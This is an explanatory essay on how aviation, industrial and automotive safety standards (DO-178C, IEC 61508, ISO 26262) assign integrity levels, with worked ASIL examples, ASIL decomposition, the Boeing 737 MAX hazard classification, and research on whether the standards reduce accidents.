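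DO-178C states that developing software to a particular level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor). Safety engineers therefore cannot use a software level in their calculations as they would a hardware failure rate. The standard also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, such as the rate at which a team finds defects, because the committee did not consider the methods' results trustworthy.

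Engineers could calculate the chance that the main unit and backup in the earlier example would both break down on one flight. But if both units run the same level A program, a programming error could disable them together, and the engineers have no probability for that. They accept the program because its developers met the 71 objectives.

Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, prints a failure rate beside each software level in its guide to DO-178C, with 10⁻⁹ next to level A. That figure is the limit for the aircraft's failure condition, but a reader could easily mistake it for the rate that level A software achieves. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the same limit for flight controls as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for very complex systems, and proposes something similar for AI. However, nobody has verified the number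 by measurement for the software in those controls.

The link between rigour and safety is therefore a judgement. Moving from level C to level B adds seven objectives and requires independence for 13 more, while the limit for the corresponding failure condition becomes a hundred times stricter. No experiment has shown that the extra work makes dangerous errors a hundred times rarer. It is reasonable to expect more checking to find more faults, and fixing them will usually make failures less likely, but this supports the order of the levels much better than the size of the gaps between them.

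The same problem limits comparisons between methods. Butler and Finelli point out that researchers can test whether voting or formal verification works better on programs of low or moderate reliability, but that for life-critical software they have to extrapolate from those results or argue without experiments. A standards committee has to do the same when it chooses objectives for level A.

### Evidence from operation

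Aircraft in service accumulate far more hours than any test laboratory. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example would fly 60 million hours in total. If its software never failed, engineers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That bound is still fifty times the limit for a catastrophic failure, and engineers would have all the evidence only when the aircraft retired.

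DO-178C lets developers use service history to meet some of its objectives, but few do. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), written for the FAA, examines why. The developer must show that the old and new installations are similar, down to the range of inputs and the rate of data exchange, and that operators reported problems in enough detail. The paper presents decision diagrams for judging such claims, and most paths through them end with the service history being discarded. It proposes an alternative that considers the whole system and ties the credit a developer can claim to a minimum period of service.

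Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, objects to giving up on numbers altogether, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Because they probably can't do so in every case, he thinks quantification is unlikely to become an explicit objective in a standard. A developer who only follows the standard could then miss a risk reduction that British practice would require in the middle band.

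Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, asks engineers for less than a full prior. They state only a belief that they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. One version starts from the probability p that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. After t hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is then at most

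(1 − p) ÷ (p × e × t), where e ≈ 2.718.

With p at 99%, the expected rate falls to 10⁻⁹ per hour after about 3.7 million hours, which 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach in a year. With p at 90%, it takes 11 years, and with p at 50%, about a century. These periods are far more practical than 340,000 years, but the fleet would have to carry passengers while the evidence accumulated. The engineers would also need grounds for their 99% before the first flight, and those would have to come mainly from the rigour of the development process.

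## From 1998: safety integrity levels and ISO 26262

Unlike DO-178C, IEC 61508 sets numerical failure targets for its levels. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, began publishing it in 1998. It applies to electronic safety functions in any industry, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles.

### The four levels of IEC 61508

A typical safety function is a valve that cuts off the feed to a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the valve and compare the estimate with a tolerable rate. Suppose the reactor would explode once in 20 years without the valve, and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. The valve has to reduce the risk 500-fold, so it can fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That limit puts it at the second of four safety integrity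 levels (SILs).

| Level | Functions that act at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Functions that act more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can calculate the rate of random hardware failures from data on each part. For software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development methods, which become more demanding from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The SIL bands therefore do not describe how often a program fails.

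Choosing the level also takes judgement. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) points out that the failure rates are quantitative but the choice between them is less so, and that industries make it differently. In the reactor example, an engineer who expected an explosion every 200 years instead of every 20 would need only SIL 1.

A third edition is close to publication. The IEC listed 13 November 2026 as the date voting ends on the edition's first part, which adds requirements for the independence of the people who carry out safety assurance.

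### What ISO 26262 covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262 in November 2011 for passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second edition, published in December 2018, covers all mass-produced road vehicles except mopeds and adds guidance on semiconductors. The training firm Omnex (2026) expects a third edition in the second quarter of 2028.

The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The third part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) explicitly excludes the systems' "nominal performance". A steering motor that pushes the wrong way is covered, but a camera system that works as designed and still fails to recognise a pedestrian falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448.

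A reactor valve is separate from the process it protects, but a car's steering electronics are themselves a source of danger, and there is usually a driver who may be able to cope when they fail. ISO 26262 therefore changes how engineers choose the level. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes a SIL as having one dimension, the probability of failure. An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) instead depends on severity, exposure and controllability.

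### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers first define the "item", such as electric power steering, and list the ways each of its functions could go wrong. In a study of steer-by-wire, NHTSA combined 24 functions with seven prompts, such as "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". This produced a list of 138 possible malfunctions, 84 of which could lead to a hazard. The agency noted that the list was not exhaustive and depended partly on the analyst's judgement.

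They then combine each hazard with the driving situations in which it could arise, and rate every combination. They disregard any safety mechanisms inside the item, because the rating is meant to determine how much protection the item needs.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
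| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of driving time | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: 1% to 10% | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High: over 10% | (no such class) |

One way to rate severity is with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale from 0 to 6. An accident is rated S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing a level 5 or 6 injury, and S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of level 3 or above.

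Exposure measures how common the driving situation is, not how often the system fails. Controllability covers everyone who might prevent the harm, including a pedestrian who could jump aside. The guide *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* says that more than 99% of drivers can avoid the accident in C1 and more than 90% in C2. It advises engineers to choose C3 if they are unsure between C2 and C3.

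The three classes together give the level, from A to D, or QM for ordinary quality management.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
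| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Half of the 36 combinations give QM, and only one gives D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the table to a sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any class, gives no ASIL.

Adding the numbers makes some sense for exposure and controllability. Each exposure step from E2 upwards means roughly ten times as much driving time, and each controllability step means roughly ten times as many drivers who would fail to avoid the accident, so adding the classes works much like multiplying the probabilities. Severity has no such scale, so it is a value judgement to treat the step from a survivable injury to a probably fatal one as equal to a tenfold change in likelihood, as the table does.

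### Unwanted steering, rated

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic when its power steering turns the wheels without a command. The car could hit another vehicle or a barrier, or roll over, so the severity is S3. People spend more than 10% of their driving time in such conditions, so the exposure is E4. The driver has almost no time to react and may be unable to steer at all, so the controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. The Japanese steering manufacturer JTEKT gives power steering the same three ratings.

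Now suppose the fault occurs on a snow-covered motorway, and such driving makes up less than 1% of all driving. Exposure falls to E2, the sum to 8 and the level to B. The steering must still be developed to the higher level, because each hazard keeps the highest level it receives in any situation. The final level would be B only for a function that could do this harm in no other conditions, such as a steering aid that works only on snow.

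The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the situations. Motorway driving is E4, but motorway driving at night, in rain and on a bend might be E2. ISO 26262 forbids dividing situations so finely that the ASIL is inappropriately lowered, though engineers still have to judge what is inappropriate.

One system can have hazards at several levels. Steering too little might rate C, because the driver still has some control. Sudden loss of power assistance might rate B, if the driver can turn the wheels without it. Salih and Olawoyin (2020) argue in *Computation of Safety Architecture for Electric Power Steering System* that this last rating has changed, because newer systems face higher steering forces and support more driver-assistance functions, so a sudden loss may be catastrophic. They call the standard's definition of controllability "not fully mature" and propose linking its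 classes to torque ranges.

Engineers finish by writing a safety goal for each hazard, for example that the steering must never turn the car by itself. The goal and the detailed requirements that follow from it have the same ASIL as the hazard.

### How far engineers agree

ISO 26262 describes the classes in words and gives examples, but experts have to decide which class applies. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that the standard offers no truly objective rating method and relies on the experts' skills and mental models. Ratings vary between people, and the same person may not give the same rating twice. The German carmakers' association has published a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes, but ratings still vary somewhat even with good tables.

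*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up. Drivers reverse out of a parking space on almost every trip, which suggests E4, but may spend under 1% of their driving time doing it, which suggests E2. For a fatal and uncontrollable hazard, E4 leads to level D and E2 to level B. Duration is the better measure for a fault that does harm as soon as it appears, and frequency for one that stays hidden until the situation arises, so an engineer has to know which kind of fault to expect before choosing between them.

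Controllability is harder to establish, because it requires evidence about people. Suppose researchers expose drivers to a sudden steering fault in a simulator, and every driver recovers. To be 95% confident that more than 90% of all drivers would recover, they need n drivers, where

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29.

For 99% of drivers, they need 299. Van Eikema Hommes adds that drivers' reactions depend on details, such as the warnings they receive, that designers have usually not settled when they assign the ASIL. Results from an older car may not apply to the new one. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, describe similar difficulties from their work on an electric motor inside a wheel.

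Figures on how often engineers agree are rare. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all concerning unintended drive force. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Engineers on ordinary projects probably disagree more often, because these reviewers had first practised on the definitions and on borderline cases, and they were checking ratings produced in earlier workshops. The 90% also includes written descriptions of the hazards, so it doesn't show how often the two disagreed about controllability.

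The same researchers asked nine AI models, including GPT-5.5, to rate 1,000 of the cases. The best model chose the correct level in 53% of them. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, the best results were 0.51 for severity, 0.32 for exposure and 0.22 for controllability. In one case, a car was slowing down at 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated controllability C1 because the driver had room to react. One model rated it C3, which raised the level from B to D.

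That mistake would have wasted money, but rating a hazard too low is more dangerous. Among cases that the experts had rated A, B or C, the models wrongly chose QM 15% of the time. When the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41%.

Some proposals would leave less to opinion. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers record the experiments behind each controllability rating, including tests with deliberate faults, so that reviewers can trace the rating to evidence. An international standard for steer-by-wire goes further and fixes some levels in advance. According to *May 2026* (2026), from the standards retailer iTeh, it defines five safety goals at levels B or D and prescribes driving manoeuvres for testing controllability. Fixing a level prevents companies from arguing for a lower one, but an industry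 can do this only if it already knows what can go wrong with the function.

### What the level requires

Once engineers have the ASIL, they look up the methods that go with it. ISO 26262 marks each method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. These are some of the entries for checking and testing individual units of software:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through of the code with colleagues | High | Recommended | None | None |
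| Formal inspection of the code | Recommended | High | High | High |
| Mathematical proof | None | None | Recommended | Recommended |
| Tests with injected faults | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | High |
| Statement coverage | High | High | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch coverage | Recommended | High | High | High |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | High |

Some methods are recommended less strongly at higher levels because a stricter method replaces them. For example, branch coverage, which is close to DO-178C's decision coverage, already includes statement coverage.

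"Recommended" has a stronger meaning here than in ordinary use. When a table lists alternatives, engineers must choose a suitable combination, prefer the more strongly recommended methods, and justify their choice. A car team at ASIL D could therefore omit MC/DC if it made a good enough case for other methods. MC/DC is one of the 71 objectives for an aircraft team at level A.

Hardware has numerical targets as well:

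| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the failure rate that is harmless or covered by a safety mechanism | None | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Share of the remaining faults that cannot stay hidden | None | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Limit on dangerous hardware failures per hour | None | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

The first row concerns single faults that could violate the safety goal. The second concerns faults that do no harm alone but disable a backup or a monitor without anyone noticing. The targets for level B are only recommendations. (The website Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)* gives level A a limit of 10⁻⁶, but ISO 26262 sets none.)

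Suppose the parts of a steering controller have a combined failure rate of 500 per billion hours. At level D, at most 1% of those failures, or 5 per billion hours, may be dangerous and uncovered. That is within the limit of 10 per billion hours, before counting combinations of faults. A controller whose parts fail 2,000 times per billion hours could meet the 99% target and still have 20 dangerous, uncovered failures per billion hours, twice the limit. Its designers would need more reliable parts or better monitoring.

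The limit for ASIL D is ten times looser than the aircraft limit for a catastrophic failure, and there are far more cars than aircraft. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, run for 365 million hours a year. If their steering hardware just met the limit, about four of them would have a dangerous failure each year. Each failure would endanger a few people rather than a planeload. As with SILs, the limit applies only to random hardware failures.

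Reviewers must also be more independent at higher levels. At level A, ISO 26262 doesn't require an overall assessment of functional safety. At B it recommends one, by someone who didn't do the work. At C the assessor must come from outside the team and report to a different manager. At D the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The hazard analysis needs a reviewer with level D independence whatever the level, which is sensible because a mistaken QM rating would remove all the later checks.

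The assessor at level D can still work for the same company. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that more independence always helps, because people who didn't work on the design may not know it well enough to spot what is missing, and companies have few experts to spare. She suggests that sound engineering by the design team may do more for safety.

### Splitting a requirement between two elements

Work at level D is expensive, and ISO 26262 lets engineers reduce it through ASIL decomposition. Suppose one controller calculates the steering torque, and a second one, with its own sensor and power supply, switches off the motor if the torque doesn't match the driver's effort. Either controller can prevent unwanted steering on its own, so engineers may develop both to level B, although the safety goal remains at D.

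The blog post *Functional Safety Decomposition* lists the permitted splits. D can become B + B, C + A, or D + QM. C can become B + A or C + QM. B can become A + A or B + QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, and so on up to D as 4, every split adds up to the original level. Engineers write B(D) for an element at level B that serves a goal at level D, as a reminder that they must still test the combined system to the standard of D.

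No failure data supports this arithmetic. Two years before ISO 26262 appeared, Ward and Jesty (2009) complained in *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis* that standards had so far presented such ideas "without any justification". The reasoning is that two moderately careful pieces of work should rarely fail together if their faults are unrelated. But Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes without talking to one another, and two controllers built from one flawed specification could also share faults.

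The split therefore requires the elements to be independent. Each must be able to meet the safety goal alone, and engineers must look for common causes that could disable both, such as a shared power supply. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the elements are not independent enough, both keep the original level.

Ward and Crozier described a common mistake in 2012. Engineers with a safety goal at level D often ask how to meet it with parts at level B, as if the lower level were the objective, and treat the independence of those parts as an afterthought. *「ASIL」分解の誤解* (sakurai, 2020) quotes their paper.

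FS-Micro's *Article #303* discusses an example from the same paper in which designers split a steering requirement between the front and rear wheels and gave each half a lower integrity level. But if the front wheels jam at full lock, the rear wheels cannot steer the car safely, so neither half meets the original requirement alone. One control unit also commanded both pairs of wheels, so a fault in it could disable both.

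Another mistake is to multiply two failure rates. If each element fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the product is 10⁻¹⁴, but its unit is "per hour squared", which isn't a rate. FS-Micro points out that engineers must also multiply by the lifetime, because the first failure may stay hidden until the second occurs. For a lifetime of 10,000 hours, that gives

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is ten thousand times worse than the naive figure, and still assumes complete independence.

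Some engineers also use decomposition to relax the hardware targets. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped develop the standard, explains that the method is for systematic errors in functions and requirements, not random hardware failures. They had seen companies apply it in several ways, some of which didn't fully match its intended use.

### Cars and aircraft compared

| | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
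|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | Severity, exposure and controllability | Severity of the aircraft failure |
| Who classifies | The carmaker, with an independent internal or outside review | The aircraft company, subject to the authority's objections |
| What the level prescribes | Graded lists of methods, and hardware targets | Objectives for software, with a free choice of methods |
| Who checks | Assessors whom the company chooses | Colleagues, and the authority as far as it chooses to take part |
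| Approval before sale | No approval under the standard itself | The authority approves the software as part of the aircraft or equipment |

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly prescribe tests of the finished product. ISO 26262 is voluntary there. A carmaker that follows it compiles one from its records, but no official has to accept the safety case before the car goes on sale. The regulator can seek a recall if a defect appears later. In Europe, by contrast, authorities approve new types of vehicle. iTeh expects the steer-by-wire standard to help companies comply with the United Nations regulation on steering.

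The two extra factors can greatly reduce a level. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. On a tightly curved exit ramp, its radar may stop detecting that car, and the vehicle may run into it. The severity is S3, but leaving a motorway rates only E2, and the standard's examples suggest C0 or C1 when a driver-assistance system becomes unavailable. The resulting rating is QM, even though the accident could kill someone. Another situation might still raise the final level, but she could not see what evidence supported such an optimistic view of drivers.

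Rating by severity alone, as she suggests, would avoid such reductions. She reports an objection that this would make cars more expensive, and a reply that mass production spreads the cost. Another difficulty is that a great many car functions could contribute to a fatal crash. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* places brake light failures at ASIL B and unwanted self-steering at D, but severity alone might put both at the highest level. Exposure and controllability help engineers direct their effort, but only to the extent that they are rated accurately.

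Neither standard covers everything that safety requires. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk" but doesn't specify precisely which risks are unreasonable, and it covers little of driver behavior beyond controllability. Like DO-178C, it concentrates on software that departs from its requirements. But Van Eikema Hommes, drawing on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's work, attributes most software-related accidents to requirements that were wrong or missing.

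## 2000 to 2020: accidents and evidence on whether the standards work

By 2014, over 22,000 certified jets were in service, and investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft carrying passengers to a software failure. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found this comforting but surprising, because in the 22 years since the standard appeared, nobody had published statistical evidence that it worked. The record shows that airliner software is very safe, but not how much of that safety comes from the standard or whether a higher software level leads to fewer dangerous failures than a lower one.

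### The safety record of airliner software

If 22,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly about a billion hours in 15 years. A billion hours without a crash caused by software would give 95% confidence that such crashes occur fewer than three times per billion hours. That rate is far below the one severe accident per ten million hours that British regulators once allowed for all of Concorde's systems together. But it is an average over many types of aircraft, so it is weak evidence about any particular new program.

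Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which would be impossible without software. These systems have largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents used to cause half of all deaths in aviation.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify the software against its safety requirements. They divide safety engineering into eight steps and trace all the failures to the step in which engineers check that the requirements themselves are right.

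The cases that Daniels describes mostly fit this claim. When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, its software followed requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. *A small taste of what we're up against* (2018) mentions 15 incidents involving software that Daniels had listed in an earlier paper, and attributes most such incidents to requirements. He suspects that others never became public.

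A count of lost airliners excludes an Airbus A330 that crashed on a test flight in 1994, and accidents in which the aircraft was not lost. Rushby knows of one software-related accident that caused serious injuries, and of several lesser incidents. Pilots also deserve some credit for the safety record. When a failed sensor unit disturbed the flight of a Boeing 777 north-west of Perth, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied on automation less than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails.

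Rushby uses the incidents to estimate what level A achieves. He calls software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Since only imperfect software can fail,

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

The software in the incidents had run for far less than a billion hours, so Rushby puts the failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. He thinks it plausible that the extensive testing of whole aircraft keeps the last term below 10⁻³. Level A would then only have to achieve a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴. Rushby acknowledges that this estimate is rough and mixes failures per hour with failures per use. If it is roughly right, a good part of the safety comes from testing for which developers claim no credit under DO-178B.

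Evidence on the difference between levels is even scarcer. Daniels cites a static analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, in which Andy German found no significant difference in anomalies between level A and level B code. Under DO-178B, level A had only one more objective than level B, so a large difference would have been surprising. Many anomalies are also harmless, and the comparison doesn't cover levels C and D, where developers do much less checking. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that level A software is far less likely to fail dangerously.

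### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and in both a faulty sensor triggered a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this function.

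The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already high. MCAS counteracted this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps up. If the pilots corrected the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels but the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

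Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and classified this failure in normal flight as major, the class for failures that add to the crew's work or reduce control. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counteract it with the controls, and follow the existing runaway stabiliser procedure if it continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

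Pilots tested the failure in a simulator, but Boeing reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that might cause it. The pilots felt heavier controls, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose dropping. A real sensor fault would also have set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots assessed the change in a simulator, and the hazard class stayed the same.

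Indonesian investigators found that because the failure was rated major, Boeing did not have to analyse it more rigorously, according to findings quoted by AirInsight. The permitted probability of a major failure is ten thousand times that of a catastrophic one. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply either, because the failure was not classed as catastrophic. MCAS could therefore act on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.

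The same sensor problem had appeared on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, with a different crew. The KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes that flight in detail. The three crews responded in different ways:

| Flight | Sensor error | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 43 | About 20° | Cut off the electric trim, and flew on with manual trim | Landed safely |
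| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements, but the last few only partly | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Apparently cut off the electric trim, then restored it shortly before impact | 157 deaths |

The crew that landed safely also took much longer to respond than Boeing had assumed. Boeing had followed guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The crew cut off the trim more than two minutes after the captain had radioed that the instruments were failing. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, had warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the three-second assumption, together with the repeated activations of MCAS, was inconsistent with a rating of major.

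The mistake was hard to catch because the reasoning was circular. Boeing rated the failure as major because it expected pilots to cope, and that rating meant Boeing could skip the analysis most likely to show that they might not. A rating of catastrophic would have forced Boeing to deal with the single sensor. Level A software would not have helped by itself, because MCAS did what its requirements specified when it received a false reading. Assigning the right level depends on a sound hazard analysis. ISO 26262 has the same weakness, because engineers can lower a level by assuming that drivers will keep control.

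The classification was one of several causes. The Indonesian report also blamed the faulty sensor and inadequate pilot training, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). The weakness in the method was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry warned that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

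Bloomfield and Rushby count the two 737 MAX crashes as a typical but egregious failure to validate requirements. Their claim about verification still holds, but only because it concerns whether software meets its requirements. Safety also depends on the requirements being right, which is largely outside the scope of DO-178C. Levy and Perl still cite the absence of crashes due to certified software as a reason to model AI regulation on aviation, but the MAX crashes are a reason to take particular care when copying aviation's hazard analysis.

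### An experiment on test coverage

Individual techniques are easier to study than whole standards. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) examined MC/DC, the coverage criterion for level A, because the industry was arguing about its cost and value with almost no public data. The study used the attitude control software of HETE-2, a scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. This program of about 6,000 lines kept the satellite pointing in the right direction, and its failure could have ended the mission.

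They first tested the program against its specification, using a simulator that supplied sunlight, magnetic fields and the satellite's own motion. These tests revealed several errors, including a threshold set a thousand times too high. They then measured MC/DC coverage and found that the tests had missed parts of the code, mostly error handling. For example, nobody had simulated a fault in the connection to the sensors. They then wrote more tests to fill the gaps.

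The extra work found errors that the first tests had missed. The programmers had recorded the state of the satellite's four solar paddles as a single 0 or 1, then changed this to four digits, one for each paddle, without updating every part of the program. One part therefore did not register that the paddles were open, and used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia. These were so close to the correct figures that the simulated flight had looked normal. Another extra test crashed the program because the code for handling a bad magnetometer reading was faulty.

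Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. MC/DC was not much harder to reach than decision coverage, the level B criterion, because only 11% of decisions combined several conditions.

Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a weaker criterion would not have been enough, but their examples support measuring coverage in general better than they support the step from level B to level A. The problem that only MC/DC revealed would have done no damage. Decision coverage would also have exposed the more serious error with the paddles, though they attribute this to how the programmer happened to write that decision. They did not compare MC/DC with spending the same time on more tests from the specification, and they warned that a single case cannot settle the question.

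Coverage can also mislead when a tool generates tests only to satisfy a coverage criterion, because those tests may find fewer faults than the same number of random ones. DO-178C's requirements-based tests guard against this.

Counting faults may also understate what MC/DC contributes. Rushby points out that tests written from the requirements can achieve such high coverage only if the requirements are very detailed, so the criterion forces developers to write them that way. It can also expose code that the program never uses. Dupuy and Leveson found some unused code in the satellite software and removed it. A different method could find just as many faults without providing these benefits.

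### Why nobody has tested a whole standard

Software standards generally assume that more demanding levels reduce risk further. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, examined how much evidence supported this and questioned some of the underlying assumptions. He also concluded that the British rule, which requires reducing risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, is fundamentally difficult to apply to software, whether developers rely on prescribed processes or on evidence about the finished product.

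The US National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) was more critical. It observed that developers of dependable systems do far more reviews, documentation and testing than others but use the same underlying methods, which it considered unable to deliver complex applications dependably. For aircraft, at least, that judgement is hard to reconcile with the safety record of airliners, but the record doesn't show which of the methods matter.

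McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to show a link between standards and accidents. Dangerous failures are too rare to provide useful statistics. The effect of a standard also depends on a company's engineers, managers and tools, and companies interpret the same standard differently.

He proposes measuring uncertainty instead. A good standard should leave engineers with fewer doubts about whether the requirements are right and whether the software meets them, and each higher level should remove more doubt than the one below. Experts could check this on paper first. If the results looked promising, researchers could run experiments with students and then study data from companies. He suspects that some standards, such as the European one for railway software, would fail. The test could expose badly designed levels, but it could not show how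 many accidents well-designed ones prevent.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA organised a workshop in 2014 on whether safety standards work. Their paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* argues that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one unless data are collected carefully. It finds aviation's good safety record unconvincing as evidence that the standard works, because careful developers might follow the standard and also build safe software without the standard being the cause. Nobody has measured the correlation between following the standard and safety either, and it would be hard to measure because standards change and some assessors are more lenient than others.

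Researchers would first have to agree on what it means for a standard to work. A standard might reduce uncertainty about a system's safety, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give officials the power to demand a better design. These effects need different tests. The stated aim of ISO 26262 is only to provide "guidance to help avoid" risks, which is too vague to test.

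Each way of testing has problems. Accident and defect records reflect real practice, but companies rarely release them and don't all count defects the same way. Experiments can show cause and effect for a single technique, but student participants may not behave like experienced engineers, who have little time to volunteer. Surveys show what people believe about a technique, which may differ from what it achieves. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect and anonymize companies' data, and that employers could let engineers take part in experiments.

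Daniels proposes a more direct comparison of the levels. One team would check existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. Another would check the same software to level C, then do the additional work for level B and finally for level A. Researchers could then see whether checking to each higher level finds more defects, and how much more effort it takes. They would not learn how many of the defects were dangerous, and OpenSSL's developers did not write it from the layered requirements that DO-178B expects.

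### What comes with the standard

Defenders of the standards can reply that the written objectives were never meant to work alone. Rushby thinks DO-178B probably does work, partly because its objectives come from experience and companies apply them diligently. But he lists other features of aviation that may keep software safe. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings shape later standards. New airliners resemble old ones, and big changes come only every 10 or 20 years. Relatively few companies build aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Boeing and Airbus have also worked closely with their suppliers, which makes safety problems between systems less likely to be missed.

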